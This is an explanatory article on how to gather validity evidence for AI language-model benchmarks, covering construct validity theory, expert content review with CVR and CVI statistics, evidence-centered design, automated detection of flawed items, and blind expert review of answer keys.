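# Validity Evidence for AI Capability Benchmarks: Face Validity, Expert Review, Think-Aloud Interviews and Item Statistics

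## What it means for a benchmark to be valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble school exams. The model answers hundreds of questions, a program counts the correct answers, and the developer publishes the percentage. Readers conclude from this score that the model, for instance, reasons well or knows medicine. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support that interpretation of the score.

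The concept of validity comes from psychological and educational testing, where test developers have established ways of gathering evidence for it. They inspect the questions, ask experts to review them and agree on the answers, interview people who think aloud while solving them, and use the results to calculate statistics for each question. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) points out that benchmarks have much the same parts as psychological tests, but the theory of validity is far more mature in psychology. AI researchers know the statistical conditions well: the questions should be a representative sample, there should be enough of them, and the test set should be independent of the test takers.

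### From construct to claim

Suppose a team writes 20 multiple-choice questions and presents them as a test of mathematical reasoning. One question is "A shop sells pens in packs of six, and Maya needs 40 pens. How many packs must she buy?", with the options 6, 6.67, 7 and 8. A model answers 17 questions correctly, and the team announces that the model reasons well about mathematics.

Mathematical reasoning is the construct, the ability the team wants to measure. Nobody can observe it directly the way one can measure a person's height, a comparison from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Each question, together with its scoring rule, is an item. The answer key lists the answers that count as correct. The score is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the announcement is the claim. Something can go wrong at every step between the construct and the claim.

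The items may represent the construct badly. If all 20 items involve division, the score doesn't measure geometry or probability. A varied set can also be unbalanced for reasons its makers never considered. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a benchmark that borrows them cannot predict how well a model works with larger numbers.

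The answer key can also be wrong. Its writer may have divided 40 by 6 and rounded down, so that the key lists 6 instead of 7. A model that answers 7 then loses the mark, while one that makes the writer's mistake gets it. If two of the 20 items are miskeyed like this, a model that solves every item correctly scores only 90%.

A score may not be meaningful even if the answer key is perfect. On 20 items with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets five right on average, and a model that can solve 12 and guesses the other eight gets 14 on average. The marking program may accept only the letter C and reject a correct answer written as "seven packs". Twenty items are also very few. For a score of 17 out of 20, the standard error, which measures how much the score tends to vary by chance, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20), or about 8 percentage points, so a model with 15 correct answers may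 be just as good.

The last step is to infer the claim from the score. This inference can fail if the questions appeared on a website that the model saw in training, because the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. It can also fail if the claim covers tasks very different from the benchmark's items. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a paper on translated benchmarks, reports that researchers found high scores on medical examination benchmarks such as MedQA did not predict performance on real clinical records.

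### Reliability without validity

A benchmark can give consistent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines reliability as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure. Suppose the team copied its 20 items from a web page, and two of the four models it tests saw that page in training. The team runs the benchmark twice, then changes the numbers in every item (for example, to 52 pens in packs of eight) and runs it a third time. The figures in this example are invented.

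| Model | First run | Second run | Same items, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (saw the page) | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| B (saw the page) | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| C | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first two runs agree almost perfectly, so the benchmark is reliable. But A and B lead only because they memorized the answers, and they fall behind C and D when the numbers are changed, so the results don't support the claim that A and B are the better reasoners. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, describes the same problem with a programming benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The chapter adds that a larger pool of items would give a more precise estimate of performance on items of that kind, but would not show whether such performance amounts to coding ability.

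Something similar seems to have happened with GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that the original questions were in the training data.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. The psychologist Samuel Messick described it as "excess reliable variance" (Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, 1995). It is reliable because the irrelevant influence is present each time, so repeating a test cannot expose it. It can lower or raise scores. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of poor readers, while a comprehension passage that some pupils already know raises theirs. For language models, Stanford AIMS Lab lists the formatting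 of the question, a preference for certain answer positions and the way the model's software splits text into units. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow for its construct, as the all-division benchmark is.

Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined, and people can reasonably disagree. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. A benchmark team cannot settle the question without defining its construct.

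Validity requires some reliability, since scores that vary at random mostly measure noise. When researchers give human questionnaires to language models, the two properties do not always appear together. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 that found reasonable validity but low reliability for a questionnaire on moral values, and another that found both properties high for a personality test, though only in 8 of 18 models. The first result looks fragile, because a score's instability limits how closely it can agree with other measures. The second suggests that evidence about a test in one model may not apply to another.

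### From types of validity to one argument

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists often equated validity with the correlation between test scores and an outside criterion, such as later grades. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together. This approach works when a good criterion exists, but psychologists had none for anxiety or intelligence that everyone could accept, and there is none for reasoning in a language model.

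Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what developers should investigate before publishing a test. It distinguished four types of validity. Predictive validity concerns agreement with a criterion measured later, and concurrent validity concerns agreement with a criterion measured at the same time. Content validity concerns whether the items are a proper sample of a defined universe of items. The committee's main innovation was construct validity, which applies when neither a criterion nor a universe of items adequately defines the quality being measured. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the reasoning for it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

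Cronbach and Meehl's worked example begins with a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, that correlation can be reported without interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but very little with social class or vocational aim. Ambition would have produced a different pattern, so it is fairly safe to reject that explanation. Confidence in the test comes from how well many results fit a theory of anxiety, rather than from any single correlation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of relations that such a theory predicts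 a nomological network.

Later practice settled on three types of validity: content, criterion and construct. Developers could treat them as substitutes and report whichever was easiest to obtain. Messick considered this view fragmented and incomplete. He argued that evidence about content and criteria belongs within construct validity because it bears on what the score means. He also included the social consequences of using a test, which many measurement specialists still regard as a separate, political matter. In his account, no single form of evidence is required or sufficient on its own, but developers must make a compelling argument from the evidence they have.

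Messick's framework was broad and hard to apply. Starting in 1992, Michael Kane made it more practical. In his approach, developers first write down every inference that leads from a test taker's answers to the final conclusion or decision, then look for evidence on each one. If one inference fails, so does the proposed interpretation, however strong the evidence for the others.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, a test could be valid before anyone had collected evidence, and a well-supported interpretation could be wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab adopts Borsboom's account of what validity is and Messick's account of how to establish it. This seems sensible, because scores alone cannot establish the causal claim. For example, correlations among four items may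 reflect two related abilities or one general ability plus two narrower ones, and both structures can produce exactly the same data.

### Five sources of evidence

The unified view is now the official one in American testing. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The current edition dates from 2014, and a revision is under way. In June, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) said the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn.

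The 2014 *Standards* treat validity as a single concept and refer to types of validity evidence rather than types of validity. They reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" because evidence supports an interpretation of scores for a particular use. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but are more doubtful when people use the same scores to measure "logical reasoning".

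The *Standards* name five sources of evidence. The table applies each to the 20-item benchmark and shows where expert review, think-aloud interviews and item statistics belong.

| Source of evidence | What one would ask of the 20 items | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Do they cover mathematical reasoning, and little else? | Expert review |
| Response processes | Do test takers reason their way to the answer or use a shortcut? | Think-aloud interviews |
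| Internal structure | Do the items relate to each other as the construct implies? | Item statistics |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores agree with other mathematics tests, and less with tests of other abilities? | Correlation with other tests and with real outcomes |
| Consequences of testing | What happens once people act on the scores? | Study of how people use them |

Expert reviewers rate how well items fit the construct and check the answer key. Both tasks provide content evidence, since under the *Standards* scoring can also bear on content. Think-aloud interviews are a standard way of studying response processes. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, observe that interest in how people arrive at their answers is arguably as old as validity itself, although the *Standards* were late to list it explicitly. Item statistics, chiefly how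 hard each item is and how well it separates strong from weak test takers, help show whether the items together measure one thing.

These methods do not address the last two rows of the table. Even if a benchmark has expert approval, an accurate answer key, sensible interview results and good item statistics, its developers still do not know whether the score predicts anything outside the test. Correlations with other benchmarks provide limited evidence, because strong models tend to do well on everything and so almost any two benchmarks will correlate, as *Gold vs. Translation* warns. Evidence for a distinct mathematical ability would require mathematics benchmarks to correlate more strongly with each other than with other benchmarks.

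Face validity, the degree to which a test looks on inspection as if it measures the construct, is not among the five. A test's appearance can make it seem more or less valid than it is. The programming benchmark from the tutorial site seems more valid than it is because it looks exactly like a test of coding. A thermometer's column of mercury does not look like a measure of heat, but Cronbach and Meehl use it to show how an instrument without face validity can come to replace the human sense of temperature that people first checked it against.

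### How often benchmark developers offer such evidence

The broadest count comes from Bean and colleagues, who published a systematic review of 445 benchmarks in November 2025. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models cut these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini then cut them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. In a sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted, it wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review. Twenty-nine expert reviewers went through the 522 papers and kept 445.

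One reviewer coded each paper with a questionnaire on its construct, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. A second reviewer independently coded a random 46 of them, which allowed the team to measure agreement over 30 questions. The two gave matching answers 68.1% of the time on average. Since some matches occur by luck, the team also calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

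where P is the observed share of matching answers and k the number of possible answers. Pure guessing gives 0 and complete agreement gives 1. The mean was 0.524, which the team describes as moderate.

Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measures its construct, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other 84% ranked models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance, as the difference between 17 and 15 correct answers could be.

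The first figure is less reliable than it looks. The reviewers counted authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, and they often disagreed about which papers qualified. Their answers matched for 53.7% of the papers coded twice, and with three possible answers that gives a kappa of (0.537 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.31. They agreed more often about the human baseline, a plainer matter of fact, with matching answers for 80.5% of papers (κ = 0.61). The team reports no agreement figure for the question on statistics. Agreement was weakest on whether a paper defines its construct at all. The reviewers judged that 78.2% of papers do, but two reviewers reading the same paper agreed on this yes-or-no question barely more often than if they had answered at random (κ = 0.07). Such disagreement need not bias the overall percentages, because errors in opposite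 directions can cancel, but small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024, so it describes academic practice more than the tests on which developers now compete. The reviewers agreed on face validity, meaning whether the task could at first sight measure what it was meant to, for 95.1% of the papers. They agreed for only 31.7% on whether anyone would really use a model in the way the task requires.

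## Judging whether the questions fit the ability being tested

The reviewers of the 445 benchmarks accepted the face validity of nearly all of them, but face validity is easy to judge because it concerns only whether a test looks appropriate. Content validity is stricter, because experts must go through the items and judge whether they cover the whole construct and nothing outside it.

### How a test looks, and to whom

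What a test appears to measure depends on who reads it. A parent who reads the question about Maya's pens sees mathematics, while a mathematics teacher may see only division and rounding. Some writers use the term face validity only for the impressions of people without expertise, which many users of AI benchmarks lack. A hospital manager choosing a model can see that a benchmark mentions drugs and symptoms, but cannot tell whether a doctor would ever need to answer such questions.

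Inspecting the items is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches gross mismatches. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of stereotyping benchmarks that found an item stating that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both statements are true, so a model that favors them probably shows knowledge of the region rather than prejudice. The published percentage doesn't reveal this problem, but anyone can see it by reading the item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes this point in arguing that developers should release their items and the models' answers to them.

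An item can look plausible and still have an unintended solution. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) gives the example of an item about recycling whose options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A reader who starts with the question finds nothing wrong, but a model given only the options could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. The model could also reach that answer through legitimate reasoning, by inferring from what the other options have in common that the question is about recycling.

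To distinguish shortcuts in the options from correct guesses about the question, the team had three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the models' success without the question suggested that 83% of the items had shortcuts. That fell to 6% once the team excluded cases in which the models had guessed the question correctly. A quick read of the items misses these shortcuts, while counting every success without the question greatly overstates how common they are. The deduction items in bAbI, an early set of reasoning puzzles, also look right, although results on them cluster by which answer is correct. Inspection can therefore give a good reason to reject a benchmark, but finding no problems is only a weak reason to trust it.

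### Defining the domain and weighting its parts

A set of questions can be lopsided even if every item looks right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities drawn from the European Union's AI Act. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for 31.2%. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

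*BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such gaps within a single ability. The user picks an ability, such as writing code, varies one facet of it, such as the programming language, and retrieves matching items from a pool of about 70,000. For most abilities, some facets had many items and others almost none. Not every gap is a fault. A benchmark meant to measure only Python programming needs no Java items, so nobody can judge coverage until the developers define the domain.

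A content review therefore starts with a definition of the domain, which developers usually take from curricula, professional standards or a job analysis. For the 20-item benchmark, the team might define mathematical reasoning as solving school problems in four areas, leaving out formal proof. Developers then write a blueprint, a plan for how many items each part of the domain should get. Blueprints often cross topics with levels of thinking, as in this invented example.

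| Area | Carry out a procedure | Solve a familiar problem | Solve an unfamiliar problem | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 30% |
| Algebra | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 25% |
| Geometry | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 25% |
| Probability | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20% |

A set of 20 division problems would leave three rows of this table empty, and the fault would be obvious before anyone tested a model.

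The topic weights in a test blueprint reflect a judgment about each topic's importance, and they affect what the total score means. When the score is a simple percentage, each topic counts in proportion to its number of items, even if no one intended that. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) includes a breakdown by topic like the one a blueprint would contain. Of its 615 questions, 110 are on strategy and 22 are on human resource management, so strategy counts five times as much in a simple average. Readers can see the balance from this breakdown, but they need a plan made beforehand to compare it with.

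In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, finance experts gave each category of criteria a fixed share of the score, so a category's importance does not depend on how many criteria it contains. The category for assumptions gets 7%, divided among seven criteria. If some of these do not apply to a task, their weight is divided among the others. When all the criteria apply, the accuracy of the final calculation is worth 10.36% of the score and the correct file extension 0.08%.

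Experts then examine each item and the set as a whole. *Item Review*, a BYU textbook chapter, advises them to look for gaps and overemphasis as well as faults in single items, and to revise or remove whatever falls short. Reviewing a large benchmark this way takes a lot of work. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, 71 experts from eight professional domains took part in a review, with records covering 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 scoring criteria. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria. The final benchmark kept 406 tasks, including 12 for which the only recorded review was by a model. The number of recommendations suggests that the experts did not simply approve what they saw, but it does not show how far they agreed with each other.

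### Turning expert ratings into numbers

C. H. Lawshe proposed a widely used measure of such agreement in 1975. Each expert on a panel calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of the N experts call it essential, the content validity ratio (CVR) is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio is −1 if no expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and 1 if all do. If 8 of 10 experts call it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6.

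The ratio an item needs depends on the size of the panel, because a small panel can agree by chance. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated the exact number of "essential" votes required. They set each cut-off so that, if every expert were as likely as not to say "essential", the chance of getting that many votes or more would be at most 5%. With ten experts, the chance is 5.5% for eight or more votes and 1.1% for nine or more. An item therefore needs nine votes, a ratio of 0.8, and one with eight votes, a ratio of 0.6, just fails. With 15 experts, 12 votes are enough, so a ratio of 0.6 passes. With five, six or seven experts, the vote must be unanimous.

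Researchers do not always apply these cut-offs. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) used a panel of seven and a minimum of 0.71, which an item meets with six votes. If each expert voted by tossing a coin, an item would get six or more votes 6.3% of the time. Even the correct cut-off is lenient. On a panel of 40, an item passes with 26 votes, even though the other 14 experts do not consider it essential. The word "essential" also suits a short questionnaire better than a benchmark with thousands of items, where almost any single item could be replaced by another.

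The content validity index (CVI) measures relevance instead. Experts rate each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the item's index is the share who give it a 3 or 4. For panels of six or more, researchers commonly require at least 0.78. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, a study of a questionnaire for medical students, applied this cut-off alongside a minimum CVR of 0.62, the figure for ten experts in Lawshe's original table. Eight favorable votes out of ten would meet the CVI cut-off (0.80) but not the CVR minimum (0.60).

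The cut-offs for the index are conventions, and researchers differ in what they do with items that miss them. *Design and validation of the Disaster Health Literacy Questionnaire for diabetes patients* accepted items above 0.79, revised those from 0.70 to 0.79 and deleted those below 0.70. *Psychometric properties of the Korean version of the Health Literacy questionnaire* treated only values below 0.50 as unacceptable, so it kept all 33 items, including one that only five of ten experts found relevant.

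An index for the whole test can be misleading too. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nurse researchers calculated it in two ways, often without saying which. Suppose all ten experts find ten of the 20 mathematics items relevant, and only eight find the other ten relevant. The average of the item indices is 0.90, which meets a commonly recommended minimum, but the share of items that all the experts find relevant is only 0.50. Lawshe used the same name for a third quantity, the mean of the content validity ratios, which would be 0.80 if the same numbers of experts had rated the items "essential".

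None of these numbers measures coverage. If all 20 items involve division and every expert rates every item relevant to mathematical reasoning, the index is a perfect 1.0. Checking the items against the blueprint shows that geometry is missing.

### Evidence-centered design

In evidence-centered design, a framework that Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed for educational testing, developers must explain why a correct answer should count as evidence of the ability. A blueprint does not include this explanation. *Developing a Multi-Agent System to Generate Next Generation Science Assessments* (2026) summarizes the framework as a chain of claims, evidence and tasks. Developers first state what they want to claim about the test taker, then decide what behavior would support the claim, and only then write tasks that could elicit that behavior.

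The pen question shows why the order matters. Suppose the claim is that a model can interpret a calculation in its real setting. The evidence would be that it rounds up because Maya cannot buy part of a pack. But 40 divided by 6 is 6.67, which ordinary rounding also turns into 7, so a model can answer correctly without taking the packs into account. With 38 pens, the result is 6.33, which ordinary rounding turns into 6. The right answer is still 7, so the item can distinguish rounding up because of the packs from ordinary rounding.

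Liu and colleagues adapted the framework to AI benchmarks. Developers first state who will use the benchmark, on which systems, and how they should interpret the results. For each of the design's five modules, developers must then describe their choices, justify them and support the justification with evidence, guided by a worksheet of 20 questions. The team tried it on three existing benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users; SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding datasets; and HELM, a larger collection that initially had 15 datasets.

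| Module | What it settles | An example of what the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the benchmark measures | SuperGLUE relies on "causal reasoning" without defining it |
| Content | Which items are available | HELM reuses BoolQ to measure social bias, with no justification |
| Adaptation | How models receive the items | BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave this to each user |
| Assembly | Which items go into the test | HELM uses up to 1,000 per dataset, without describing the selection |
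| Evidence | How answers become scores | Developers often justify metrics only as standard practice |

These faults concern how the choices were justified, but some of the choices may still be sound. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they could have missed explanations published elsewhere. They did not use the framework to build a benchmark or test whether it leads to better ones, and they warn that developers may fill in the worksheet as a formality.

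In *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark*, Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) built a Russian-language test of pedagogy. They started with Russia's professional standard for teachers and picked out duties that an AI assistant might take over, such as designing individual learning programs and reviewing students' work. Experts divided the field into 16 content areas, from classroom management to the teaching of mathematics, and listed the topics in each. The test's blueprint crossed these topics with three levels from Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals: reproducing knowledge, understanding it and applying it.

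Thirty-four specialists, 14 of them with doctorates, received training and wrote 3,936 multiple-choice items. Each item then went through three reviews. Supervisors checked its topic, level and answer, test developers checked its construction, and project managers checked that it followed rules specific to language models, such as avoiding hints that only a machine could use.

GPT-4 answered 39.2% of the items correctly. It did better on understanding (48.2%) than on reproduction (43.9%) or application (41%), although the taxonomy treats reproduction as the lowest level. The team suggests this may be because its writers avoided very simple factual questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the method matters more than the score. A blueprint makes the method's weaknesses easy to see. Each area received about 250 items, which gives classroom management the same weight as the teaching of computer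 science. The duties include designing programs and reviewing work, but the items ask models to choose among options, and Kardanova and colleagues accept that this format may miss more complex thinking. Some items also have several correct options, and a partly correct selection earns no credit, so the score may partly reflect the marking rule.

Both proposals are at an early stage, and there is little sign that benchmark developers have adopted either. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, covers the five modules and the use of evidence-centered design to create benchmarks. More recent work uses evidence-centered design with language models for student tests. The science-assessment system uses AI to generate them, and *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) applies the approach to scoring essays.

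### Flaws in how items are written

An item can belong in the blueprint and still fail because of its wording. Teachers have long used lists of rules for writing multiple-choice questions, and Balepur and colleagues turned one such list into an automated check for AI benchmarks. Their tool, BenchMarker, searches the web for copies of an item, tests for shortcuts in the options as described above, and has language models judge the item against 19 rules that researchers had used to study nursing exams. Under these rules, the question must be clear and have a single best answer, the wrong options must be plausible, and the grammar must not give the answer away. Numerical options should be in ascending order, and "none of the above" should not appear.

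The team ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, and on revised versions of some of them. The table shows four of the results. MMLU is a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag asks models to pick the most sensible continuation of a text. MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag are their revised versions. The last column gives the average accuracy of ten models.

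| Benchmark | Items found online | Items with shortcuts | Share of the 19 rules broken per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% | 84% |

An average MMLU item breaks about two rules, and an average HellaSwag item about eight. Educators consider an item with two or more violations unacceptable. By that standard, seven of the 12 benchmarks probably have over 90% unacceptable items. But some rules matter more than others. For example, listing numbers out of order is a much smaller problem than having two correct answers.

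These figures depend on the accuracy of the tool's predictions, which the team checked against 8,042 human labels. Computer science graduate students supplied 3,919 of the labels for benchmark items, and the rest came from an earlier study of university exams. When a second student labeled a sample, the two students agreed at least 84% of the time on each kind of flaw.

For writing errors in benchmarks, the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 82% of the time, while a judge that always answered "no flaw" would have matched 74%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53. For shortcuts, the best model reached 82% agreement and a kappa of 0.61. On the university exams, where flaws were rare, Gemini's 86% agreement was lower than the 93% a judge would get by never reporting a flaw. Of the items the web search flagged, 86% really were online, but its reported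 scores imply that it missed over two-fifths of the items that were online. The tool therefore seems good enough to compare benchmarks and pick out items for a person to read. It is not good enough to delete items unsupervised, and the team advises against relying on it alone.

Models scored lower on items with writing errors. Averaged over the benchmarks, the ten models correctly answered 75% of the items with two or more errors and 84% of the others. The difference was in the same direction in all 11 benchmarks that had both kinds of item, and on MMLU the figures were 77% and 83%. The evidence on online copies is weaker. On MMLU, models scored 85% on items found online and 75% on the rest, as expected if they had memorized some answers. But in eight of the 12 benchmarks, they scored slightly lower on the items found online. Shortcuts made little consistent difference to scores.

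The comparison cannot show that bad writing causes the lower scores, because badly written items may also cover harder material. Separating the two effects would require correcting the wording and retesting the same models. The team repeated the analysis with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate an item's difficulty while accounting for the test takers' ability, and again found that items with writing errors were more difficult. These items also separated strong models from weak ones better than clean items did, so screening items by how well they separate models would not have caught them.

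The choice of items can change which model ranks first. When the team removed items with two or more violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less.

Revising items can also add flaws. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by using a language model to write more wrong options. According to the tool, the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes and lists "zero" as the answer, but "does not change" is also an option, and models that choose it are marked wrong. When the team asked three models to rewrite faulty TruthfulQA items, about two-thirds of the rewritten items still had two or more errors, and more than half had a new error.

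### Exams written for people

Items from student exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically, which is a good reason to reuse them. They also appeared online more often, typically as flashcards or on tutoring sites. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 papers introducing multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. Several of those papers had taken their items from exams and assumed they were of high quality.

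An exam that works well for people can omit abilities that need to be tested in a model. Examiners plan for differences between candidates and leave out abilities they can assume all candidates have. A medical exam does not check whether a candidate can count, remember what a patient said five minutes earlier, or give the same answer when the options are reordered. People with the medical knowledge usually have these abilities too, so a pass supports a broad conclusion about their competence. A model may have the knowledge but lack these abilities, and the exam contains no items that would reveal this.

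Kardanova and colleagues add that exams were designed for people, who get tired and have no limitless database to draw on. They cite the argument that professional exams mostly test subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and neglect practical skills. They propose deriving a benchmark's content from the job the model is supposed to do. They advise against fitting the content to the model's training data or choosing items because current models fail them, since the score would then no longer reflect what people need from the model.

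Human limits also determine the size of an exam. Candidates can concentrate for a few hours and compare a handful of options, so examiners include only a few items on each topic. A model can answer thousands of items, so developers who borrow an exam can keep its topics, write many more items for each, and add rows to the blueprint for abilities the examiners took for granted.

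## How expert panels establish the answer key

A blueprint specifies what the items should cover, but someone still has to decide the correct answer to each one. Anyone can check the pen question by dividing 40 by 6. Many benchmark questions can't be checked this way, such as why an experiment failed or how a certain kind of person would react to bad news, so their developers rely on expert judgment.

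### From a draft to an agreed answer

An expert writes the item, marks the answer they consider correct and adds a rationale explaining why that answer is right and the other options are wrong. Two or three other experts in the field then answer the item without seeing the key, and the developers measure how often the experts agree. If everyone chooses the marked answer, the item normally goes into the benchmark. If anyone differs, an adjudicator, usually a more senior expert, reads the rationale and the objections and decides whether to keep, revise or drop the item.

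Experts disagree with a key for different reasons, so counting votes is not enough for this decision. On the pen question, one reviewer may have divided wrongly, in which case the item can stay as it is. Another may object that the shop might also sell single pens, so the wording needs to rule that out. A third may notice that the author rounded down and that the key lists 6 instead of 7. A reworded item is in effect a new item and needs new reviewers, since the old ones know which answer the author wants.

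### Answering before seeing the key

Expert review gives much stronger evidence for an answer key when reviewers reach the same answers independently, without seeing the key, than when they read the key and say whether they approve of it. Showing reviewers the key saves developers time, but a reviewer who reads a confident rationale only has to find it plausible.

A hypothetical example compares reviewing items with and without the answer key. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 draft items are miskeyed, and that a reviewer solves 80% of items correctly, with mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options. Without seeing the key, the reviewer matches it on 720 of the 900 sound items. The reviewer matches the key on a miskeyed item only by choosing the same wrong answer, which happens 6.7% of the time, or on about 7 items. About 1% of the matching items are therefore miskeyed. Now suppose the reviewer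 sees the key first and approves 95% of the sound items and half of the miskeyed ones. Of the 905 approved items, 50 are miskeyed, or 5.5%. To match the blind reviewer's error rate, a reviewer who sees the key would have to catch about 92 of the 100 miskeyed items.

Blind answering also produces false alarms. In the same example, the reviewer disagrees with the key on 180 sound items, about two-thirds of all the disagreements, and the adjudicator has to go through every one. Some developers therefore add a step in which the reviewer sees the key after answering and says whether they now accept it. This separates careless slips from real disputes, but if a reviewer changes their mind at this point, their approval of the key is no longer blind.

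In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of check on a benchmark about fictional characters. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 the answer key and all the background material and asked it to flag faulty items, but it flagged none of the 673. Three experts answered 176 of the items without the key, and at least one of them disagreed with it on 19. An adjudicator later upheld the key on all 19, so the model may have been right to pass them, but a check that passes every item doesn't help reviewers decide which ones to re-examine.

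Blind answering also differs from double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names but reviewers may still see the answer key.

### What agreement is worth

Raw agreement between experts needs the same correction for luck that Bean and colleagues applied to their reviewers. If two experts agree on 80% of a set of four-option items, where guessers would agree on a quarter, their chance-corrected agreement is

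(0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

On true/false items, two people who guess agree half the time, so the same 80% agreement gives a chance-corrected score of only 0.60. Cohen's kappa for two experts and Fleiss' kappa for more than two also correct for chance agreement, but they estimate it from how often the experts choose each option.

Agreement is useful because a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose three experts each choose the right answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such experts, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. On very hard items, the majority is less accurate than its members. If the three experts are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the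 time.

This calculation assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated, which is its weak point. Experts in one field often trained on the same textbooks, and if they can look things up, they may find the same web page. The table shows what happens if all three experts rely on a common source for some share of the items and so give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. They answer the remaining items independently, as before.

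| Items answered from a common source | Majority is right | All three agree | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 51.3% | 99.8% |
| A quarter | 87.2% | 63.5% | 92.0% |
| Half | 84.8% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| All | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

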